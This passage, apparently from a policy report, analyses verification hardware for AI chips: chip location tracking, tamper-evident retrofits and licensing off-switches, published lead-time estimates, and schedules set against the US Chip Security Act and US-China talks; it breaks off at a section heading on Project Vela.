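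All this demand is for the easiest function, locating chips. Nvidia's location software uses security features already on its chips, so the company has not had to buy an enclosure or a guarantee processor. The Chip Security Act would make chips' locations known but would not give anyone the power to switch them off. Foster says that next year he will propose requiring each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. That might require stronger hardware, but one congressman's plan is a poor reason to order a production run.

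Early work can also become redundant if a manufacturer is willing to do it itself. Nvidia built its own location tool, so an outside funder who had already paid for a complete one would have duplicated much of that work. The money would have been well spent only if the outside project had pushed Nvidia to act sooner, or had tested the security of such tools more independently than a manufacturer would.

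### Harm: when the hardware makes matters worse

In the cases so far, the funder loses money or time. Hardware that reaches the market can also leave people worse off than if nobody had built it.

Hoefer warns that any system for tracking chips would immediately become a cybersecurity weakness. Attackers might feed it false locations or use its records to find where sensitive computing takes place. His related claim that tracking cannot work at scale looks weaker now that Nvidia reports such wide coverage, though results from cooperative customers don't show how well tracking would work against smugglers. The more a device can do, the more harm an intruder could cause. An intruder who took over a location service could corrupt or steal its records, while one who took over a licensing system might stop thousands of chips at once. A designer can reduce this risk by separating the ability to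 measure from the ability to shut down, and by giving outside experts time to test the device, which is harder when rushing to meet a political deadline.

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that badly implemented mechanisms could help governments spy on citizens and suppress legitimate activity. The pressure to monitor more could also grow. Scher and Thiergart consider a future in which people pool gaming cards to train large models, so an agreement might have to cover consumer hardware, with major consequences for privacy. Hardware that releases only an agreed total protects well against wider monitoring as long as its rules stay the same. But a device built to accept new rules can also accept a rule that makes it report more, so its owners depend on the law and on whoever signs the updates to prevent that.

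Foreign customers may distrust verification features from the start. China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could. TRT World reports that security specialists think location can be verified without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality, and that Nvidia planned its software as an optional update.

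The specialists are probably right about what is possible, but a Chinese buyer needs to know what a particular device does. The manufacturer's denial can't settle that if outsiders can't inspect the firmware. The Chip Security Act would only locate chips, but that doesn't help either, because one of its sponsors already plans to follow it with licences. Americans were similarly suspicious of the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s to which officials would have held the keys.

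This distrust can defeat the purpose of the hardware. If customers turn to chips without the feature, verification covers a smaller share of the world's computing, and rival chipmakers gain business. The open designs that FlexHEG calls for are the best answer, especially if both sides develop them together. But developing them together takes longer and requires showing a rival how the protection works.

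### Lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still control it but knows too little about its effects to say what control it needs. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

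For AI chips, the Collingridge dilemma is a reason not to wait. As more chips without verification features are installed, companies plan their data centres and budgets around them. If a government waits until it knows exactly which rule it wants, the rule may require expensive replacements or retrofits that the equipment's owners will fight. Ord's near-sighted researcher has the opposite problem, because she acts before she knows enough.

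The dilemma also applies to verification hardware because it is a young technology. Once a mechanism is in most AI chips, manufacturers and inspectors will have arranged their procedures around it, and replacing even a poor standard will be difficult. Collingridge described a related trap in energy planning called the hedging circle. Planners expand supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seems to confirm the forecast. Similarly, if installed chips count training operations, regulators might keep writing rules about training because the chips can check compliance, even after most of the danger has moved to deployment.

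Collingridge studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, among other cases. He found that inflexible technologies tend to have long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and to depend on specialised infrastructure. A worldwide requirement to put a secure processor beside every AI chip would have most of these features. When the cost of correcting a mistake was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs and wanted several alternatives kept open. Prototypes and small trials meet those criteria much better than a mandate does.

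*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less disabling than he suggested. Regulation of car pollution caught up even though countries had put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Regulators have done best where they understood how the harm arose, as with known pollutants, or where a few competent organisations ran the dangerous facilities, as with nuclear power. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and hard to define. Catching up late is a success only if nothing irreversible has happened by then.

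AI has features of both groups. The largest data centres are few and have skilled operators, so a government that started late might still be able to control them. But AI models can do many things, and people can copy them. If a dangerous model had already spread to ordinary computers, verification hardware fitted later to data-centre chips would not cover it.

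## Estimating how long the hardware takes

Published estimates for verifiable AI hardware range from under two years to about twelve. Much of the gap arises because some estimates are for a tested prototype, others for a product on sale, and others for enough installed equipment for a government to rely on. A planner can compare them by splitting the job into stages and finding the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. The finishing date changes only if a step on that chain takes more or less time.

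### Specification, design and testing

Work starts with a specification, which sets out what the device must measure, which attackers it must resist and how much it may inconvenience its owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for FlexHEG, from accurate timekeeping to fitting standard server racks. None of the main published estimates gives a separate range for this stage. The nearest figure is in Forecasting AI Futures, where Ånestrand adds about a year because he expects chip firms to start serious work only after governments have drafted a policy. Hiring engineers to write a specification doesn't ensure that two governments will agree on it. A team can avoid part of the wait by starting with parts that different designs share, such as key storage.

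For the design stage, Petrie and Aarne divide an outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million into four projects:

- a tamper-evident enclosure, at 2–10 person-years
- a guarantee processor, at 2–4 person-years to study existing network cards and 10–40 to design an open circuit that manufacturers could build into theirs
- a trustworthy record of what the chips computed, at about 24 person-years
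- software that checks the record against a rule, at 4 person-years for basic rules and 10 or more for sophisticated ones

That adds up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. Thirty people could do it in one and a half to three years if the work divided perfectly, but each project needs results from the one before. The processor needs the enclosure's protection, the record needs a processor that outsiders trust, and the checks need the record. Much of the work can still overlap. Engineers can develop the record on an ordinary programmable network card and secure it later, and they can write the checks using logs from existing AI software. More money shortens the design stage, but once the parts have to fit together, most extra staff would be waiting for others to finish.

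A prototype can be built early. In November 2024, the FlexHEG project demonstrated one that relied on detailed power measurements. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one retrofit version in under two years. But a prototype may show only that a measurement works when nobody interferes with it.

Adversarial testing is harder to schedule. An attacker might replace a chip's firmware and then disturb the voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can make the chip repeat the check several times, but if the weakness is in the circuit, they may have to make a new chip and attack that one too. More money can pay for more attackers and samples, but it doesn't remove the need to redesign after a failure.

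Experience with smaller devices suggests that high security is rare. Petrie and Aarne count only four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the certification scheme for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though someone did break an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well the four would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for an AI chip also has to let out far more heat than these devices do. For a tamper-evident enclosure, Petrie and Aarne want usable results within one to three years, ideally including an attack by outside experts. Some testing can begin before any new design exists. For example, CNAS proposes a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips.

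### Production, installation and replacement

A feature built into the AI chip has to follow the manufacturer's schedule. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding changes to all leading designs would take one to four years. Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, but according to sources Petrie and Aarne cite, major changes take three years from design to rollout. A government can pay a chipmaker to prioritize the feature, but it can't do much to shorten the time a factory needs to make a chip.

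*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal, would spread thousands of security blocks across each chip, each enforcing an operating licence. A physical attack on a single weak point could defeat a simpler off-switch in firmware, according to the proposal. The circuits may be small. Ansari puts each block at under 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use under 400 million, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Space on the chip is therefore unlikely to delay the work, and the time goes into testing the design and getting it into a product.

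Retrofits don't depend on the chipmaker's schedule, but they still have to be manufactured. Scher and Thiergart expect mass production of monitoring equipment to take months to years and to require little new technology.

A device meant for two rival states also needs a check that the finished chip matches its published design. Without one, neither state can rule out a back door added at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists scanning a chip for this purpose among the unsolved problems. Engineers can develop the scanning method while they design the chip, but they can't scan the chip until it has been made.

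Money shortens installation more than any other stage. Suppose a million chips sit in 125,000 servers and a crew needs four hours to fit each server. The work would take 500,000 crew-hours, so at 1,500 hours per crew per year, 333 crews would finish in a year and 1,000 crews in four months. An international programme would also have to find installers whom both sides trusted, which may limit the number of crews more than wages do.

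The time needed to replace old chips matters mainly for features built into new ones, because chips already in use lack those features. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Paying owners to retire chips early could shorten this.

### What the published estimates measure

| Source and date | What is delivered | Time | Adversary | Chipmakers' help |
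|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Adequate hardware security for AI chips | 18 months–4 years | Depends on context, up to openly hostile | Leading firms do the work |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | One retrofit, designed and tested | Under 2 years | States | Strong political will assumed |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Secure processors and enclosures added to existing chips | 1–3 years | States | Strong political will assumed |
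| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | New secure chips making up most of the stock | 2–5 years | States | Strong political will assumed |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Retrofit or firmware version in use | 2–4 years if integration is easy | States, with inspections | Useful, and essential for firmware |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | New chips displacing old ones in frontier work | 3.7–7.9 years | States | Clock starts when the maker begins work |
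| Forecasting AI Futures, 2026 | Tamper-proof chips throughout major data centres | 6–12 years | States | Cooperation and ample funding |
| Ansari, April 2026 | On-chip counting of operations, widely deployed | 5.5–8 years | States, for treaty use | Leading firms do the work |

These estimates are expert guesses. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their figures and assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Petrie and Aarne call their figure for design changes rough. The main measured input is the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power, which they take from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

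Two other reports give timelines too vague to plan a schedule around. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a timeline of "within a few years" for data centres. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude in their summary that states could "eventually" verify compliance. They also expect that determined states could get round both built-in features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on the problems they list.

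The summary of the CNAS report estimates 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms. But in Forecasting AI Futures, Ånestrand reads a table in the full report as giving 4 to 8 years for full tamper-proofing. He says the table covers several kinds of adversary and gives separate times for minimal and ideal solutions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that security good enough for some settings would take 18 months to 4 years, while the ideal version against a hostile state would take 4 to 8 years. This fits CNAS's plan, which proposes tamper-evident devices as the next step and works towards full tamper-proofing over later generations of chips.

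Another possible explanation is that the longer range already includes deployment. According to Ansari, the CNAS report estimates 18 months to 4 years for development, then another four years for wide deployment. The total of 5.5 to 8 years has the same upper end as Ånestrand's reading of four to eight years. Ånestrand subtracts a year from his range for progress since 2024, then adds three to five years for replacing old chips, which gives 6 to 12 years. If the four to eight years already included deployment, he has counted it twice and the answer should be three to seven years. The explanation based on different levels of security seems better, because the lower ends of 5.5 and 4 years don't match. Until someone settles the point, a planner should use the CNAS summary's range only for hardware that inspectors will visit.

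Scher and Thiergart also disagree with Petrie and Aarne about how long new chips would take. The low end of Scher and Thiergart's range is two years, which is less than Petrie and Aarne allow for replacing old chips alone. Normal sales would not replace chips that quickly. Two years could be right only if governments forced old chips out of use or greatly increased production, which they might do in an emergency.

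The eight rows contain far fewer than eight independent opinions. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG report, and Scher and Thiergart thank his co-author James Petrie for discussion or feedback. Ansari and Ånestrand both take their development times from CNAS. Agreement between these sources therefore adds little confidence.

### What has happened since the estimates

CNAS's shortest estimate, 18 months, ran out in mid-2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip counting of operations as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. Scher and Thiergart estimated about two years ago that a retrofit would take less than two years, and the FlexHEG work appears to have stalled. Forecasting AI Futures mentions two start-ups doing related work. TamperSec is developing physical protection for existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware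 that destroys itself if tampered with. Little is publicly known about how secure their products are.

The estimates assumed an effort that nobody made, so they may still be right, but a decision-maker can't subtract the years since 2024 from the published ranges. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. By their own estimate, a well-funded project begun in April 2025 would have finished a retrofit between 2027 and 2029.

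Location checks have gone better. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the checks would take two to four years, and about two years later Nvidia reported that its location tool covered more than 100,000 chips. That timing is close to the short end of their range. But the tool uses existing security features, so its progress is weak evidence of how long a new enclosure or processor would take.

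### A schedule for a retrofit

Suppose an outside team builds an adapted network card inside a tamper-evident enclosure, the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising for third parties. The durations below are illustrative but consistent with Petrie and Aarne's ranges.

| Stage | Months needed | Can start after | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 | Decision to begin | 6 |
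| Network card and processor | 15 | Specification | 21 |
| Enclosure | 12 | Specification | 18 |
| Records and checking software | 12 | Specification | 18 |
| Combined prototype | 3 | Card, enclosure and software | 24 |
| Attack tests, one redesign and a retest | 9 | Combined prototype | 33 |
| Production | 6 | Retest | 39 |
| Installation | 9 | Production | 48 |

The critical path runs through the specification, the card, the prototype, the tests, production and installation:

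6 + 15 + 3 + 9 + 6 + 9 = 48 months

The enclosure and the software have three months to spare. With twice as many people, the enclosure team might finish by month 12, but the programme would still take four years because everyone would be waiting for the card. A second failed test would add as much as nine months.

A much larger budget could save time in two places. It might cut the card work from 15 months to 12, but the enclosure and software would not be ready any sooner than that, so saving more time would require speeding up all three. Twice as many installers might save another four and a half months. In this example, the two savings together would shorten the programme from 48 months to about 40. The remaining steps have to happen one after another, and the team could shorten them only by accepting less testing or a simpler device.

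A simpler device might be worth accepting. With the manufacturer's help, the team could update the firmware on network cards already in use and skip much of the design and production. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that basic firmware measures are achievable in months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that using firmware to add operating licences to current chips would take one to three years. They think these licences are very unlikely to stop a state unless inspectors or cameras guard the hardware.

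### How the installed base grows

The stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every ten months, according to the title of an Epoch AI analysis that Petrie and Aarne cite. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, if a new feature takes three years to reach the market, the stock without it will have grown about twelvefold by launch. More than 90% of the computing power to be replaced will have been installed after work on the feature began.

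To see how long replacement then takes, suppose that every new chip carries the feature and nobody retires an old one. If the total stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the old chips' share after *t* years is

*s* = *g*^(−*t*), and so *t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln *g*

The answer depends heavily on the share a government can tolerate and on the rate of growth:

| Share of computing power still in old chips | Stock doubles every 10 months | Stock grows 1.65 times a year |
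|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 1% | 5.5 years | 9.2 years |

At the faster growth rate, old chips would still provide about 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years, the two ends of Petrie and Aarne's range. The slower rate comes from Forecasting AI Futures, where Ånestrand calculates that new chips would take 1.4 years to match the computing power of the old ones. Half the total would still lack the feature at that point. He raises the figure to three to five years to allow for slower production, delivery and installation. At his growth rate, old chips would still provide 22% of the total after three years and 8% after five.

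Rapid growth therefore increases the unequipped stock before the new chip is launched, but dilutes that stock faster afterwards. If growth never changed, launching a year later would simply mean finishing a year later. If growth slows in between, the wait after launch also gets longer. Petrie and Aarne doubt that growth can continue at this pace past 2030, because computing would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. A feature launched in 2030 might then face a stock built up at 2.3 times a year but diluted at only 1.65 times, and the wait for the unequipped share to fall to 10% would rise from 2.8 years to 4.6.

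A small share of the world's chips can also be a large number. If the world's stock equalled 50 million H100s, the last 1% would equal 500,000, enough for five training runs of 100,000 chips each. Whether that matters depends on who owns them, because old chips spread across a thousand small firms are less worrying than the same chips collected by one government.

Retrofit plans also have to allow for new chips. Over the four-year schedule above, the stock of computing power would grow about 28-fold at the faster rate. The number of chips would grow less, because newer chips are more powerful, but ordering only enough devices for the chips in use at the start would still leave far too few. Scher and Thiergart suggest fitting the devices to new chips on their way to data centres as well as to those already installed. Otherwise, chips without devices would start to accumulate again once the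 retrofit ended.

### A schedule for a new chip

A new chip has fewer stages that an outside team can control:

1. The specification takes 6 months.
2. Design, trial chips, attack tests and the start of production take 36 months, using the three-year figure for major changes.
3. The old chips' share falls to 10% after another 33 months, if the stock keeps doubling every ten months.

The total is 75 months, or a little over six years. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish in spring 2033. Counting only from when the manufacturer begins work, as Petrie and Aarne do, gives 69 months, near the middle of their range.

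All three steps are on the critical path. Outside laboratories can develop an enclosure in parallel, as CNAS recommends, but finishing it early wouldn't bring the chip forward. The feature has to pass its attack tests while the manufacturer can still change the design. If testers found a serious flaw after that, the feature might have to wait for the next generation. A delay of 18 months would move the finish to autumn 2034. If growth in the stock also slowed to a factor of 1.65 a year, replacement would take 55 months instead of 33, and the programme would end in the second half of 2036.

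Until the last step, extra money has less effect here than on a retrofit. At that step, paying owners to scrap or retrofit old chips could save years, though scrapping all of them would be very expensive. A government could also settle for covering the largest data centres first and rely on inspectors or export records for the remaining chips.

### Where schedules go wrong

The most common mistake is to count a prototype as deployment. In the retrofit schedule, the combined prototype is ready in month 24 of 48.

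Adding up the shortest time for every stage is another error. If each of six stages had a one-in-three chance of meeting its shortest estimate, independently of the others, all six would do so only once in 729 attempts. A planner should add middle values, then allow for at least one failed test. Slow outcomes are more likely than they would be if the stages were independent, because an uncooperative chipmaker would delay several at once.

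Planners can also easily start counting too soon. Petrie and Aarne count their 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chip manufacturer begins actively working on the feature. A grant to an outside laboratory doesn't start that period, however good the laboratory's prototype is. Anyone who wants the feature in new chips should therefore treat getting a manufacturer to commit engineers as an early milestone, and record each month of waiting as a delay to the whole programme.

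## Estimating when the hardware will be needed

Whether a four-year programme is too slow depends on when someone will have to rely on the hardware. Export controls, domestic rules for AI developers or an agreement between rival states could each create that need. Each needs its own estimated date, because they have reached very different stages and require different standards of proof. Export officials mainly need a good chance of noticing that chips have gone missing. A government that gives up a military advantage under a treaty needs evidence that would remain reliable even if the other side's best engineers attacked the system.

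### Export controls: a likely deadline in late 2027

The earliest need comes from the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025), a US bill on tracking exported chips. The original version would have required every advanced AI chip sent abroad to have a way to verify its location, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). That month, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable reported. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act and two other measures aimed at China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration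 had not endorsed them.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to keep the measures in the final package. Eastland's sources say the bills changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not yet passed it. A year earlier, a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia, with White House support, got another chip bill removed from the defence package. The Chip Security Act is still in this year's package after the stage at which an administration usually lobbies for final changes.

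The deadlines have grown longer since Cotton's original text. In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor in the House, offered a detailed text as an amendment to the House defence bill. The table compares his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) with Cotton's original. The final law may differ from both.

| | Cotton, May 2025 | Huizenga, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
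| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Requirement to use them | Within 2 years of the study, if Commerce judges them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the study |
| Ways to check a chip's workload | Named as part of the study | Not named |
| Physical changes to chips for location checks | Not mentioned | Commerce not directed to require them |

An amendment filed in August with the House Rules Committee (2025) had already extended the first deadline to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also found the longer deadlines in the March committee text and assumes they are due to pressure from the chip industry.

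If the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026 with Huizenga's deadlines, the Commerce Department must report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and require a mechanism by the end of that year.

New hardware could not be ready by that date and would not have to be, because Huizenga's text limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Commerce could also accept inspections or company statements instead of signals from the chip. Location checks through firmware might take as little as six months to introduce, according to an IAPS estimate in Transformer. They would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia has already said it will require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tracking tool.

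The standard of proof is also modest. Under Huizenga's definition, a mechanism can qualify if it shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Commerce could require companies to report when a check fails to confirm this. A missing reply would then start an inquiry, and investigators could determine whether someone had diverted the chip.

Stronger hardware might be needed later. The study due by the end of 2028 must examine how well different methods prevent tampering, what they cost, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them on a large scale. Commerce could then require enhanced mechanisms by the end of 2030. Both could happen sooner. Attack-test results could therefore be useful to a hardware team well before anyone needs installed devices. On the retrofit schedule in the previous section, a programme begun in January 2027 would finish those tests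 in autumn 2029, too late for the first study but in time for the follow-up due at the end of that year.

Export rules are also starting to cover who uses a chip. In November the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from using large clusters of chips in other countries. It also restricted shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies have trained models, according to The Standard. Such rules could eventually create demand for workload checks, but a planner shouldn't count on that demand soon. Cloud companies can start by checking who their customers are, and Huizenga's text no longer names workload checks in the study.

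### Domestic rules: no date yet

A government would need the hardware domestically if it required AI developers to prove claims about their computing and stopped accepting their own figures. This might happen after a developer is caught misreporting a training run or after a serious accident. Ansari found that regulators still rely on developers' figures. The Chip Security Act would probably not change this in the United States, because Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to regulate chips inside the country.

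Forecasting AI Futures describes how the EU could amend the AI Act to require developers of the riskiest models to use chips with verification features, so that officials could check reports of training computation, tests or accidents. Ånestrand expects somebody to propose such an amendment before 2028. He thinks it would probably take between six months and three years to pass, and that many AI companies and their customers would oppose it.

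Unlike with a foreign state, a regulator can demand records from a domestic company, question its staff and fine it for lying. Hardware adds most to these powers when the facts can change between visits. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives the example of proving that a model in use is the one that passed certain tests. The company could load a different model the day after an inspector confirmed this. Tamper-evident equipment that kept a signed log would probably be enough to catch the switch.

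### An agreement between rival states: talks without limits to verify

Two rival governments would need verification if they agreed to limit training or restrict the use of powerful models. Each would have to assume that the other had skilled engineers, an intelligence service and a reason to cheat. Each would also have to trust the device, so American equipment designed to keep chips out of China is an unpromising place to start. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected to adding the three chip measures to the defence bill.

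The United States and China are talking about AI, but the plans they have announced contain no limits on it. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, and that another summit was expected in Miami in December.

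Neither government needs new chips to send a warning or exchange testing methods. But exchanging methods could create a need for new chips later. If the two countries agreed on tests that a model must pass before use, each would want to know that the other was running the model it had tested.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from the main AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodo welcomes the letter and could benefit from funding for such tools. The letter is good evidence that people in the industry see a possible need, but it requests research without setting a deadline for using the results. Amodo writes that it needs guidance from companies and governments on what to verify first, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

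In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems can start work without new hardware. Under global cooperation, rivals might refuse that access and want hardware instead, but that part of the proposal is the furthest from a commitment.

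### What the published forecasts cover

In early 2026, Forecasting AI Futures published forecasts with deadlines for all three needs. Ånestrand writes that his probabilities feel somewhat high even to him. The last column spreads each forecast's probability evenly over the years up to its deadline, treating "by 2030" as the start of 2030.

| Event | Forecast | Deadline | Equivalent chance per year |
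|---|---|---|---|
| The US enacts a location-check requirement for exported chips | 50% | Before 2028 | 29% |
| The EU requires verification features, including simple firmware | 25% | Before 2029 | 9% |
| Allied countries coordinate on developing or installing tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware | 35% | By 2030 | 10% |
| The US and China sign a treaty on AI development that involves verification hardware | 15% | By 2030 | 4% |

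If *F* is the forecast and *n* the number of years it covers, the yearly chance *p* is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/*n*)

For the treaty, that gives 1 − 0.85^(1/4), or about 4%. If the deadline were the end of 2030, it would be about 3%.

The definitions are broader than a planner's idea of need. A non-binding treaty counts, and allied governments could meet the third forecast's definition by working together on development without installing anything. The treaty figure also rises if suitable hardware already exists, so it partly depends on the decision the planner is trying to make.

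The American forecast is now out of date. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who on 3 December, the day of Scott's approval, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The defence bill has passed every year, so about 85% now seems reasonable for the Chip Security Act. The chance that the law makes location signals compulsory for every exported chip is lower, because Commerce might still let some exporters rely on inspections.

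Views on when very capable AI will arrive differ widely. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, while Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts it surveyed, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 and using a demanding definition of it. These dates are poor estimates of when the hardware will be needed, because a government might act years before AGI out of worry, or might find negotiation impossible once AGI has arrived.

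### Turning a forecast into a chance for each year

An even spread is convenient, but political events bunch together. A planner can allow for this in three steps:

1. Define the need as an event that somebody could check, such as an agreement that requires evidence from inside both countries' data centres.
2. For each year, estimate the chance that the event happens then, supposing that it has not happened already.
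3. Multiply together the chances that it does not happen, and subtract the result from one.

Suppose a planner thinks a US-China agreement is very unlikely in 2027 and 2028 but more likely after a new American president takes office in January 2029. The yearly figures below are invented for illustration.

| Year | Chance in that year if not before | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
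| 2028 | 4% | 6% |
| 2029 | 8% | 13% |
| 2030 | 12% | 24% |
| 2031 | 12% | 33% |

The 2029 figure, for example, is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92), or about 13%. Writing down the yearly chances makes them easy to revise. If a summit produced a draft limit on training, the planner could raise the chances for the next two years and leave the other years unchanged.

The planner should make a separate estimate for each piece of hardware, counting only the rules that would require it. The 85% chance for the Chip Security Act counts toward the estimate for a location check. It adds almost nothing to the estimate for a secure processor beside every AI chip, because existing features are enough for the Act's first deadline. Adding the chances for all three needs would make the processor look far more urgent than it is.

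### A 10% chance each year

A planner with no strong view about particular years can start with a constant chance. Ten per cent is close to the yearly equivalent of Ånestrand's forecast for allied coordination. The chance that the need arrives within *n* years is then

1 − 0.9^*n*

The estimated chance that the hardware will be needed is 19% within two years and 41% within five. If work starts now, a two-year retrofit would have about a one-in-five chance of being late, and a new chip that takes five years would have about a two-in-five chance. Both lead times are optimistic. The next table adds the longer schedules from the previous section, along with lower and higher chances of need.

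| Time until the hardware is usable | Late if need is 4% a year | Late if 10% | Late if 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, a fast retrofit | 8% | 19% | 36% |
| 4 years, the retrofit schedule | 15% | 34% | 59% |
| 5 years, a fast new chip | 18% | 41% | 67% |
| 6¼ years, the new-chip schedule | 23% | 48% | 75% |

The length of the delay matters as well as its likelihood. At 10% a year, a government would go without hardware it needs for an average of a little over two months with the two-year retrofit and about 13 months with the five-year chip, counting cases in which the hardware is on time as zero. The chip is late about twice as often, but its average delay is nearly six times as long, because a need that arises in the first year would go unmet for at least four more years.

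Advance notice can shorten the gap. Huizenga's text allows a year between the law and the requirement, and a treaty might do the same while the two sides agreed on procedures. With one year's notice, a two-year retrofit is late only if governments adopt the rule in the first year, which has a 10% chance of happening. For the five-year chip, the chance of being late falls from 41% to 34%. A planner should include notice in the estimate only if the rule is likely to allow it, and an agreement made during a crisis might not provide any.

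A low chance of being late doesn't by itself justify a project. If the chance that the hardware will be needed is 4% a year, there is an 82% chance that nobody needs it within five years. A two-year retrofit might then sit in storage while the chips it was designed for go out of use.

### Whether new chips would come too late anyway

Ånestrand acknowledges that developers could build highly dangerous AI before tamper-proof chips are in wide use. He expects those chips between roughly 2032 and 2037, or a year later if work waits for a policy. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would therefore expect new chips to arrive after the most dangerous period has begun.

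He proposes using less complete hardware sooner. Governments could start with firmware updates, then fit tamper-evident equipment in the major data centres and send inspectors to check it, while engineers continued to develop tamper-proof chips. He thinks the tamper-evident stage could be in place between about 2029 and 2033, or again a year later if work waits for a policy. He considers these dates feasible with substantial funding and help from chipmakers, but he expects neither at first.

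Some of that work has begun. Amodo says it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, in which network taps record traffic so that a verifier can repeat some of the computation and compare the results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both descriptions come from companies with an interest in the field, but published failures would help anyone deciding whether to expand the work.

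Partial hardware is a strong option for export controls and domestic rules, where investigators can follow up a suspicious reading. It is weaker for an agreement between rivals, who may not admit the inspectors that tamper-evident equipment depends on. It is also little help to someone who expects a crisis in 2028, when the realistic choices are inspectors and firmware on existing chips.

A new chip could still be useful if it arrived late. If two governments signed an agreement in 2030 and relied at first on retrofits and frequent inspections, chips that arrived in 2033 could reduce the number of inspections and make the agreement easier to keep. The case for starting on the chip now therefore depends on how much the years after 2033 matter. Someone who thinks the outcome will be settled by 2030 should spend the money on retrofits and inspections, but someone who accepts Ord's median of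 2038 has good reason to pay for the new chip as well.

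## What happened to earlier verification technology

The lead times and dates of need in the last two sections are forecasts about equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Governments and companies have built verification technology before the rules were known, and their experience helps check those forecasts. This section covers nuclear test monitoring, the measurement of plutonium from dismantled warheads, an American encryption chip of the 1990s, and the security features Nvidia now uses to keep track of its GPUs.

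### Project Vela, from 1959

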